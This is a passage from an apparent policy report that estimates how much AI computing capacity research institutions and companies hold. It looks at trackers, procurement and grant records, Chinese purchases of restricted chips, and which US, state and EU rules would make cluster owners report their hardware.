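| Gautschi-AI, Purdue (US) | 160 H100 | 160 | yes, in 2025 | no |
| Ferranti, Tübingen (Germany) | 120 H100 | 120 | – | no |
| Jetstream2, Indiana (US) | 360 A100 | 110 | – | no |
| KAIROS, Toulouse (France) | 64 GH200 | 64 | yes | no |
| Expanse, San Diego (US) | 208 V100 | 26 | too slow | no |

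Only four of the 12 machines are in the State of AI index, but those four have about 83% of the group's capacity. A list can therefore capture most of the capacity in a sector and still miss most of the owners. All 12 machines have public chip counts, so they are not a random sample, and neither proportion applies to universities in general.

We give a range for DeltaAI's chip count because the sources disagree. ACCESS describes 114 servers with four chips each, or 456 in total, while the State of AI index gives 608 and cites the operator's documentation. The university may have expanded the machine after ACCESS wrote its entry. The higher figure is a third larger than the lower one, which suggests that records of even well-documented public clusters can quickly go out of date.

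The ACCESS catalogue also suggests that American academics share little AI capacity through this programme. The Nvidia GPUs with listed quantities total roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of them in DeltaAI. The rest include 440 A100s in Delta, 64 in Purdue's Anvil, and the GPUs in Bridges-2.

### A survey that cannot supply a total

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 50 institutions and includes installations that reached 100 trillion FLOP/s or had at least 100 GPUs. It reports that university computing capacity grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry.

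The survey has no table of GPUs by institution, so nobody can add up its results or check them one by one. Its figures of 760 chips for Texas A&M and 10.7 petaflop/s for Gautschi-AI do match the universities' own pages.

Other figures in the survey are contradictory. It calls Gautschi-AI's 10.7 petaflop/s the best result by an American university on the June 2025 Top500, but elsewhere gives 17.2 for Florida's HiPerGator AI and 23.5 for Frontera, at the University of Texas at Austin, which it describes as the most powerful machine on any American campus. It also ranks Gautschi-AI 68th. That seems inconsistent with Stanford's account that a slightly faster result would have placed only 87th a year earlier, since a given speed normally drops down the list over time.

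The survey's closest figure to a total is its estimate that campus systems "deliver 50 PF sustained" (50 petaflop/s). That is almost exactly the sum of the six machines listed just above it (HiPerGator AI, Torch, Stampede2, Delta, Anvil and Expanse). Those six do not include Frontera, Gautschi-AI or the dozens of smaller clusters that the survey says it examined. The figure also measures 64-bit speed, which is a poor indicator of AI capacity.

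The survey reports that a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, shared by several universities, hosts "tens of thousands of modern GPU devices". If true, this would change the estimate of research capacity, but the survey gives no breakdown. Harvard, one of the members, lists 1,144 GPUs in its largest documented AI cluster, and even ten thousand H100s would be nearly twice the size of Isambard-AI. The claim is too uncertain to include in an estimate until the universities publish a count.

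### National laboratories and computing centres

Government machines are much larger, and the public lists record most of the big ones. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 22% of Colossus's March 2025 performance according to Pilz and colleagues, which is about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Tuolumne, a smaller Livermore machine of the same design, has about 4,700, judging by its core count on the Top500.

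Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 AMD chips, equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s at AMD's advertised speed. The State of AI index lists 7,168 A100s in Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2,560 GH200s in Venado at Los Alamos and 2,240 A100s in Polaris at Argonne. It also lists the large European and Asian centres, the biggest of which are Germany's JUPITER, with 23,536 GH200s, Switzerland's Alps, with 10,752, and Japan's ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200s.

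Aurora, at Argonne, is difficult to convert to H100-equivalents. The advertised 16-bit speed of its Intel chips would put it above 50,000, but its measured speed on low-precision tests is about a fifth of the advertised speed. Pilz and colleagues call El Capitan the largest public AI supercomputer, which implies that Aurora is below 44,000. A range of 10,000 to 50,000 covers most of this disagreement.

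Smaller laboratory machines are easier to overlook. Derecho, a weather and climate machine at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, has 328 A100s, or about 100 H100-equivalents. ACCESS lists these chips, but the State of AI index does not. It is hard to tell from the Top500 how much of a mixed machine like this is useful for AI, because most of its servers have only CPUs.

Two planned machines at Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, could soon greatly increase the government total. Together they would have 110,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is more than all the other research machines in this section combined. The State of AI index lists both as announced, and the laboratory describes them as still in planning.

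### Company research clusters

Drug, energy and finance companies also run clusters for their own research. Five have published enough detail, or have detailed enough Top500 entries, to estimate the size of their clusters. The figures for the two energy companies come from core counts in the June 2025 Top500, which Shu and colleagues reproduce.

| Owner and field | AI chips | H100-equivalents | On the Top500 | In the State of AI index |
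|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, finance | 4,032 GB300 | 10,000 | – | yes |
| Eni, energy (HPC6) | 13,300 AMD MI250X | 5,200 | yes | no |
| Roche, drugs (several sites) | 2,176 Blackwell | 5,000 | – | yes |
| ExxonMobil, energy (Discovery 6) | 4,032 GH200 | 4,000 | yes | no |
| Eli Lilly, drugs (LillyPod) | 1,016 B300 | 2,300 | too slow | yes |

As far as the evidence shows, none of these companies appears on both lists. Energy companies have long taken part in the Top500, and fast 64-bit arithmetic is useful for their simulations of what lies underground. Lilly chose 1,016 B300s, which are designed for AI. They have nine times Marlowe's capacity for AI work but would reach only about 0.9 petaflop/s on the Top500's test, less than a third of the score needed to make the list.

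The State of AI index misses Eni's machine because that machine uses AMD chips. It also misses ExxonMobil's machine, which uses Nvidia chips and was among the 20 fastest computers in the world in June 2025. A regulator would have needed both lists to find all five.

Every machine in the table is above the mid-size range, except perhaps Roche's, because the company has split its chips between sites in the United States and Europe. This is probably because large clusters are more likely to be publicized. The figures for Lilly and Jane Street come from Nvidia, which has an interest in advertising its large customers. A bank with 200 H100s has little reason to announce them, and Nvidia has little reason to mention the sale. These five cases show that company research clusters can be large, but not how many mid-size ones exist.

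### How much there is in total

The named machines can be added up, provided that those on the June 2025 Top500 are still running.

| Group | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| National and university machines in the State of AI index | 73,000 |
| El Capitan, Frontier, Tuolumne and Finland's LUMI | 69,000 |
| Aurora | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Academic clusters missing from the index | 3,000 |
| Five company clusters | 27,000 |
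| Total | about 180,000 to 220,000 |

The first row leaves out chips that are still being installed. The fourth row covers 14 machines with published counts, from Harvard's Kempner cluster down to Anvil.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, based on sales of about 20 million and assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit rather than 16-bit speed, but the result is the same for Nvidia's recent chips. On these figures, the named research machines have between 1.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI capacity. Their share is probably lower now, because companies have added a lot of hardware in 2026.

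This is far below the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found for government and university owners in March 2025. Their figure is a share of their dataset, which contained about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Public owners therefore had roughly 170,000, close to the total for public machines in the table. If the researchers had found nearly all the large public machines but only 10–20% of world capacity, the real public share was between 1.5% and 3%. It could have been 15% only if they had missed public machines as often as company ones, which they thought unlikely.

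Twenty of the named machines are mid-size, with between 60 and 2,000 H100-equivalents each. Together they have about 11,000 H100-equivalents, which is around 5% of the named research capacity and less than 0.1% of the world's.

The evidence does not support a full total. It includes almost no Chinese research machines. Epoch AI publishes its Chinese data without names and with rounded figures, and the State of AI index leaves out chips made for the Chinese market. There is also no basis for estimating how many company clusters have gone unreported. For universities, assumed numbers can show how much the missing machines might matter. If 1,000 research universities worldwide own an average of 20 to 200 H100-equivalents each, beyond the machines already counted, they would add 20,000 to 200,000. The total would rise to between 200,000 and 420,000, or 1.3–2.6% of world capacity at the end of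 2025. The upper average is generous, since it would give almost every university a cluster nearly as large as Marlowe. Both the number of universities and the averages are assumptions, and nobody has measured either.

### What laboratory-owned machines could add

Servers that professors buy for their own groups could be a large part of a university's hardware. Stanford's condo cluster, Sherlock, consists mostly of such servers. If its 1,176 GPUs are on average between a tenth and half as fast as an H100, they amount to about 120 to 590 H100-equivalents, which is between half and more than twice the capacity of Marlowe, Stanford's flagship machine. An official who counted only Marlowe could therefore miss more than half of Stanford's computing capacity.

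Research papers offer some indirect evidence of the servers that laboratories keep outside shared clusters like Sherlock, because authors often name the chips they used. Air Street and the search company Zeta Alpha count these mentions in openly available AI papers. Air Street Press projects 15,327 mentions for the A100 in 2026 and 9,823 for the H100 and H200. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that costs far less, has 6,557, up 9% from the year before. Air Street links its popularity to the many small academic users.

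These figures count papers, and one card can appear in many papers, so they do not measure how many cards laboratories own. They suggest that a good deal of academic AI research runs on hardware that no tracker is designed to record. The State of AI index counts only data-centre GPUs, and a desktop computer with two gaming cards will not appear on the Top500.

Consumer graphics cards in laboratories probably add little capacity. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If 10,000 laboratories each had eight of them, the 80,000 cards would equal about 13,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the world total. Germany's JUPITER, a single site with a published chip count, has nearly twice as much.

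## Can purchasing, grant and usage records fill the gaps?

Buying a cluster creates paperwork, even if no tracker lists the machine. Researchers apply for money, a purchasing office invites bids, a supplier sends an invoice and computing staff write instructions for users. An analyst who collected these documents could find machines that are missing from both the Top500 and the State of AI index. The number of machines found would depend on who paid, how they bought the hardware and whether the law required them to publish the details.

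### The paper trail of one cluster

The ACCESS catalogue entry for FASTER, a research cluster at Texas A&M University, lists 180 servers, 240 Nvidia GPUs (40 A100s and 200 T4s) and the number of the grant that funded them. The grant came from the Major Research Instrumentation programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research.

The table shows the records that a purchase like this usually creates at an American public university, although practice varies.

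| Record | Who holds it | Is it public? | Does it give the number and type of chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant award | NSF | yes | sometimes, as planned |
| Board approval | governing board | usually, for large purchases | rarely |
| Tender (invitation to bid) | purchasing office | usually, above a threshold | usually, as a minimum |
| Contract notice | purchasing office or state | often | sometimes, but often only supplier and price |
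| Delivery note and invoice | purchasing and accounts offices | on request | usually |
| Asset register | property office | on request | server and cost, but not always the chips |
| User guide | computing centre | usually | usually |
| Acknowledgements in papers | authors and journals | yes | sometimes, but often only the cluster's name |

Grant awards are the easiest of these records to find. NSF publishes the recipient, the amount, the dates and a summary of the project. But researchers write the proposal before they buy anything, and they may end up with different chips from the ones they proposed. Some computing grants also pay for hardware of little interest to an AI regulator. For example, the ACCESS catalogue lists an NSF grant number for Ookami at Stony Brook University, but Ookami consists of 176 servers with a Japanese general-purpose processor, plus a few test servers with two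 Nvidia V100s between them.

NSF requires researchers to acknowledge its awards in their publications, so a search for FASTER's grant number should lead to at least some of the papers that used the machine.

A tender shows what a university wanted to buy. Invoices, delivery notes and the asset register are better evidence that the hardware arrived. US grant rules require universities to record the serial number, cost, location and condition of equipment bought with federal money, and to check it physically at least every two years. The register may list a whole server or rack as one item, so an analyst might still need the invoice to learn which GPUs are inside.

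User guides and catalogues usually describe the hardware best, but can be out of date. The FASTER entry still describes the cluster's fast network in the future tense, presumably because someone wrote that part before the machine was finished.

The T4 is a low-power chip with about 65 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so FASTER's 240 GPUs amount to about 26 H100-equivalents. Someone who saw only the GPU count might think FASTER was as large as Stanford's Marlowe, which has more than nine times its capacity. The catalogue entry for ACES, another Texas A&M cluster, lists several kinds of AI chip, including the H100, but gives no quantities.

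Freedom-of-information laws can give the public access to the records in the middle of the table. Anyone can ask Texas A&M for its invoices under the Texas Public Information Act. State laws of this kind generally don't apply to private universities such as Stanford and Harvard. Someone could still use the federal Freedom of Information Act to ask NSF for a private university's successful grant proposal, but Stanford paid for Marlowe itself, so there may be no such proposal. In the United Kingdom, the equivalent law covers most universities and normally gives them 20 working days to reply. Universities can withhold some details, for example if releasing them would harm a supplier's commercial interests.

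### Thresholds and other holes

How much purchasing records reveal depends largely on how large a purchase must be before the buyer has to announce it. To convert that threshold into a number of chips, an analyst needs a price per chip. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 chips for US$1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each.

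In the European Union, a public university must advertise a purchase worth €216,000 or more before tax in the EU's tender database, Tenders Electronic Daily. The UK's threshold for universities is about £208,000 including tax, and notices appear on Find a Tender. Either amount buys about eight chips at $30,000 each, the number in one typical AI server. Sixty chips, enough for the smallest mid-size cluster, would cost about $1.8 million before servers and networking, so a university could hardly buy a whole mid-size cluster at once and stay below the threshold.

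A university could build up a large cluster over time. European and British rules forbid a buyer to split one purchase to avoid the tender threshold, but several professors who each buy a server with their own grants may be making separate purchases. A condo cluster like Stanford's Sherlock could grow this way without a single large tender.

Framework contracts hide larger purchases. A group of universities agrees terms with several suppliers in advance, and each member can then place orders without a new open tender. The original notice gives a maximum value for all members' combined orders over several years. EU law does not require a separate notice for each order, so the database may show that the group can buy servers but not which members bought them.

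The United States has no single database of university purchases like the European one. Each state sets its own purchasing rules, and many universities run their own bidding sites. Federal databases list grants but not what universities bought with them. NSF has capped its instrument grants at $4 million, which would buy about 130 chips at $30,000 each and leave nothing for the rest of the machine. A larger university cluster will usually need money from another source, so NSF records may cover only part of the cluster.

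Chinese universities often publish much smaller purchases. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (November 2026) covers 26 procurement and corporate records, including Wuhan University of Technology's purchase of four A100s for 344,000 yuan (about $48,000). A European university could spend that much without an EU-wide notice. However, Chinese notices are scattered. For example, the notice for the H200s in the headline was on the website of the buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University.

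Donated and borrowed machines may leave no purchase record. For example, D. E. Shaw Research designed Anton 2, a machine for simulating molecules, and provides it to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center free of charge. Anton 2 is not an AI cluster, and ACCESS does list it, but a donated rack of AI chips in a private university's laboratory might appear in neither a tender nor a catalogue.

### AI chips found through tenders

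Journalists and researchers have used tenders most intensively to look for restricted American chips in China. The United States has limited sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022, but buying them is not illegal there, so Chinese universities had little reason to hide their purchases. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, published in January 2024, covered more than 100 tenders in which state bodies bought A100s. Most buyers bought small batches. Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, bought six A100s to train a deep-learning model.

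The more recent records are similar. The table lists purchases from the 26 records that Reuters reviewed in November 2026, with the price per chip calculated from the totals.

| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,000 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 257,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 | 355,000 |
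| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 81,000 |

These purchases add up to 20 chips, fewer than three full servers. The 56 chips in the C4ADS fact sheet, from contracts over six and a half months, would be too few for the smallest mid-size cluster even if one university had bought them all. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, published in June 2026, identified more than 25 universities and laboratories that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, and at least seven that wanted H200s. It found no sign that they were seeking large numbers. Tenders are therefore good at revealing the small purchases that trackers miss, but these investigations looked for restricted chips at institutions of concern and were not designed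 to count everything a university owned.

Prices can help when records are incomplete. The two A100 purchases in the table cost nearly the same per chip, so an analyst who knew the model and the total price could reasonably estimate the number of chips. This only works if the order contains little else. C4ADS found that restricted chips are often part of large orders covering many products and suppliers. One of its examples, a medical AI platform at Peking University, is a single "lot" of network equipment, storage and servers.

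Many procurement records do not name a chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Only about 540, or 14%, name AI chips by model. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so a notice that gave only the server's brand would appear to describe a purchase of Chinese hardware.

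In the largest contract in that study, China's National University of Defense Technology awarded 396 million yuan for a cluster of 474 servers, or about 835,000 yuan per server. At the A100 prices in the table, that could pay for eight A100s in each server, nearly 3,800 in all, but the servers might contain few AI chips or none. The price and number of servers are not enough to tell whether this is one of the larger research clusters in the country or a conventional supercomputer.

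### Delivery, origin and use

Not every tender leads to a purchase. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, found that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips, including one with eight A100s for Harbin Institute of Technology. Two more universities had published tenders for similar servers, but the documents did not show whether they had bought any. A Shanghai Maritime University tender cited in the C4ADS fact sheet had not yet led to a contract.

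John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, said the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military, according to Thubron in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. That claim is reasonable for records that confirm a completed purchase, but WireScreen also reports failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the 3,800 records cannot all count as evidence for it. WireScreen sells this kind of business data, which gives it an interest in making the records sound conclusive.

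For large projects, planned and installed computing capacity can differ enormously. Reuters' *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, from November 2026, drew on more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. The projects were worth more than 23 billion yuan in total, but this figure includes buildings and power systems as well as chips, and covers both planned and finished projects. In Gansu province, a company awarded a construction contract for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia chips. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* points out that the documents do not show that any of the chips arrived. Counting that project as a working cluster would add more capacity than all the small university purchases in these investigations combined.

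Even a confirmed delivery may not show where the chips came from. Reuters' April 2024 article *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* examined hundreds of tenders and identified ten buyers that had obtained restricted chips after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. It could not determine whether the 11 sellers had used stock from before the change. Nvidia said the tenders specified products exported before the restrictions. The chips' origin matters much more to an export-control office than to someone who only wants to know what hardware a university has.

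Buyers often state a purpose, sometimes a specific one. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school wanted H200s to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A military cyber unit in the WireScreen study required servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program. But these are plans at the time of purchase, and they don't show outsiders what the chips later ran or how heavily they were used. McFaul, Bresnick and their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of AI-related documents from the Chinese military, including hundreds of requests for US-designed AI hardware. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick state that these documents do not allow them to assess the scale of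 use.

A laboratory's web page or a paper that names its hardware may be better evidence of use than a tender or contract. Bloomberg found that several blacklisted institutions described on their own websites the older Nvidia chips they were already using.

### Rented chips

Northwestern Polytechnical has rented more chips than it has openly bought. Reuters found that the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts in January 2026 for access to servers with eight H200s each. It also found that the university rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s. The suppliers keep the hardware, so none of it should appear in the university's asset register.

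Rental contracts do give a rough idea of how much computing was bought. One of the H200 contracts cost 441,700 yuan. If it covered one server for the full seven months, it provided about 41,000 chip-hours at a little under 11 yuan each. That is close to the 10 yuan per chip-hour in a notice for H800s at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

An analyst can also use the price of 10 yuan per chip-hour to estimate how much computing a larger contract would buy. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan framework agreement under which the Chinese military's logistics force can rent GPU time from a company called Paratera. The full amount would buy about 2 million chip-hours, or around 230 chips running all year. That is nearly as many chips as Marlowe has, although the real number depends on the chip models and on how much of the agreement the military uses.

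Rented chips are easy to count more than once, first in the cloud company's data centre and again in each customer's contract. An estimate of how much hardware exists should therefore leave rentals out, but an estimate of how much computing a university can use should include them.

### Records that disappear

AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports a second purchase of two H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical, from September 2026. By 12 November, the day after Reuters published its story, neither that purchase notice nor the one Reuters had reported was still accessible. AFP does not give a reason, but the timing suggests that the university removed them because of the attention. An analyst who had saved only links to the notices would have lost the evidence.

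Something similar may have happened with larger Chinese machines. Pilz and colleagues note that US sanctions often followed announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s, including sanctions on several national supercomputing centres. They think this is probably why China began to release less information. One of the sanctioned centres, in Jinan, still obtains Nvidia AI products, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). Some sources remain despite the secrecy, and the number of Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues could add to their dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024.

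Public records are most useful while their publishers have nothing to fear from releasing them. If a government used tenders to punish buyers, they would probably publish fewer the following year. Universities would have less reason to withhold information from an agency that only wanted national totals.

### Shared machines and usage accounts

Programmes that share machines between universities also produce hardware catalogues and records of the hours people use. The ACCESS catalogue describes the whole of FASTER, but only 30% of the machine's computing resources go to researchers nationwide through the programme. Records of ACCESS jobs would therefore leave out most of the work done on FASTER. A university that doesn't share its machines has no reason to appear in either the catalogue or the usage records.

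The catalogue has three entries with overlapping descriptions for Neocortex, a Pittsburgh machine, so anyone adding up the list could count it three times. Neocortex's main processors are made by Cerebras, and Voyager, a San Diego machine, has 336 Intel training chips. These chips are not GPUs, so a search for "GPU" or "Nvidia" could miss both machines.

Some figures that look like usage are really capacity. ACCESS lists "about 1.5M node hours per year" for Ookami (a node is a server), which is its 176 servers multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. Records of actual usage can give a cluster's minimum size. Marlowe delivered 3 million GPU-hours in its first 23 months, which required at least about 180 GPUs. It has 248, so this estimate would be more than a quarter too low.

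Research grids, which link computing centres at many institutions, often publish usage records but give less detail about their hardware. ACCESS describes the pool run by the US-based OSG Consortium only as a "virtual" one made up of members' resources, and does not list its chips. EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, publishes processor time by country and site. Grids developed these records for ordinary processors, and hours on those processors cannot be converted into a number of AI chips.

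The University of Chicago's planned usage site would be much better for this purpose. The university's Data Science Institute intends to show the number of installed GPUs and their combined 16-bit speed without sparsity, which converts directly into H100-equivalents. The site would also separate the hours when jobs have chips reserved from the hours when chips are idle or unavailable. A reserved chip can still do very little work, so even these figures would not measure training compute.

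### How much an analyst could reconstruct

The United States is a reasonable test, because some of its records are very good and others do not exist. An analyst could start with NSF awards, the ACCESS catalogue and universities' user guides, then send public-records requests to state universities for invoices and asset registers. Within a year, one person could probably identify most of the central clusters at large public universities, along with their chip models and approximate chip counts. Self-funded machines at private universities would appear only if the universities chose to describe them, as Stanford and Harvard do. Coverage of servers in individual laboratories would be patchy everywhere, because it would depend on how each university fills in its asset register.

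A national list would probably be one to two years out of date by the time it was finished. Reuters found Northwestern Polytechnical's October purchase within three weeks, but it was looking for individual transactions. The C4ADS fact sheet, published in July 2026, covers contracts up to mid-January, and WireScreen's study, published in June, stops at the end of 2025. Both were about six months behind when they came out, and neither had to wait for universities to answer requests, as a national list would.

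Purchase records also don't show when a machine was retired. Universities announce new machines but seldom announce when they switch off old ones, so an analyst would have to assume how long each machine stays in use. If the analyst assumed five years and many clusters ran for eight, the list would omit older machines still in use. Asset registers could correct this at universities that record disposals.

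The same effort would reveal very little about company research groups. When a company buys AI chips with its own money, there is no grant award or public tender to find, and the company has no duty to answer freedom-of-information requests. The purchase is recorded in the company's and the supplier's accounts, which an outside analyst has no right to see.

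## What can regulators see under existing law?

A government can require a company to report its hardware, whereas an outside analyst has no right to see the company's invoices. The United States nearly required such reports for computing clusters in 2023 and 2024, but the threshold was far above any university machine. Of the rules now in force, AI laws apply to models, export controls to chips that cross certain borders, and energy laws to buildings that use a lot of electricity. The energy laws reach furthest into the mid-size range, although legislators did not write them with AI training in mind.

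### The American cluster rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", which would include universities.

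Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Stanford's Marlowe meets the first two conditions, since its servers share a site and a 400-gigabit network. It is nowhere near the third:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

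That is about 50 times the top of the mid-size range and 400 times the size of Marlowe. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not specify a number format, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out at the time. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 50,500 chips would have been enough, which is still 25 times the top of the range.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10²⁰ threshold, specified that sparse arithmetic did not count toward it, and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so the rule could have covered a cluster split between sites if the link between them was fast enough.

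Under the proposal, an owner would have emailed BIS every quarter about any cluster above the threshold that it owned or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, so the public would not have gained a new list of clusters.

The proposal's definition of "company" could include academic institutions and research centres, but BIS expected no reports from them. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

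The order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, which could have affected a university laboratory. The threshold was 10²³ operations instead of the usual 10²⁶, and 60 H100s at 40% utilisation reach it in about seven weeks. BIS left these models out of its proposed rule and said it would cover them in a separate survey. A laboratory that crossed the threshold would have reported the model and its safeguards, but a cluster of that size would still have been below the separate threshold for machines.

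BIS sent a mandatory survey to likely developers of large models in January 2024, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed duty never took effect. Some proposals for an international treaty would set much lower limits for clusters, but none is law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, as copied in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish information including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.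 A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its approach to catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of the model.

The law does not require any of these documents to state which chips trained the model, where they were or who owned them.

SB 53 does not exempt universities, and many large ones exceed its revenue threshold of $500 million a year. They fall outside the law because of its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need four years to reach.

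New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law. The compute and revenue thresholds are the same. The main difference for research clusters is that New York's law includes an explicit exemption, which California's lacks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

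The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. A New York university that sold access to a frontier model could hardly call that part of its work academic research. Stanford could not use this exemption because it is not in New York. The bill separately exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions with a shared computing centre. Under the amended text, universities would not lose their exemption if they later transferred intellectual property rights to companies. Jones Walker, a law firm, says they would, but it was probably describing the earlier version.

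Neither state imposes duties on anyone merely for owning a cluster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or uses other developers' models is not a frontier developer. If a university rented its cluster to a start-up, the start-up would have to determine whether it had crossed the threshold, and the university would not have to file anything.

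New York will know more than California about who the developers are. Those with revenue above $500 million must file a statement with their names, business addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The addresses are for offices, and developers don't have to disclose in the statement where they train their models or whose chips they use.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is harder to classify. Both laws count the compute used for the original model together with the compute used for later changes. The wording leaves some doubt, but a laboratory with 100 chips that spent a weekend adapting an openly available model already past 10²⁶ operations probably would not have trained a frontier model. Both definitions of a developer refer to the compute that "the person has used", and the laboratory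 would have used very little.

These thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company, which would be easier if the state knew who had the necessary hardware. The legislature noted that smaller companies' models might pose serious risks in future and need further laws.

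### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has lower thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will be met, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months at 40% utilisation, so the largest mid-size clusters could barely train such a model on their own. A cluster of 500 H100s would need more than a year and a half.

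The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set 10²³ FLOP of training compute as the indicative threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Any mid-size cluster can do that much computation within two months. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

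Most university work still falls outside the Act because of two exemptions. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A university can therefore train a large model, study it and write a paper without notifying anyone. It is less clear whether the exemptions still apply if the university then releases the model for general use in Europe. Even if it built the model for research, others may use it commercially, and the Act can treat a free release as supplying the model to the market.

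Training Stanford's PSI-32B probably took about twice as much compute as the European marker, but that alone doesn't determine whether the EU duties apply. PSI-32B is a model of physical scenes and may not generate anything on the Commission's list, its purpose is research, and the duties could apply only if Stanford supplied it in the EU.

The developer of a covered model must document the training compute, training time and energy used, and give this information to the Commission on request. A regulator who knew the chip model could use the first two figures to estimate the number of chips, provided that the run was continuous. The estimate would not reveal the cluster's owner or address, and it would leave out chips that the run didn't use.

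Universities often publish their models openly, and the Act exempts most openly licensed models from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. So even when the Act covers a university's model, the Commission may have no right to the compute figure that would have pointed to a cluster.

### Export controls

Export licensing creates something closer to a record of hardware, but only for some countries. An American university that buys chips from an American supplier needs no export licence, so BIS learns nothing from the sale. Exporters need a licence to send H100-class chips to China, Saudi Arabia and some other countries, but generally not to Germany, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in a restricted country. BIS should therefore have a file on the 2,800 GH200 chips at King Abdullah University in Saudi Arabia, but it has no reason to have one on the 120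 H100s in Tübingen.

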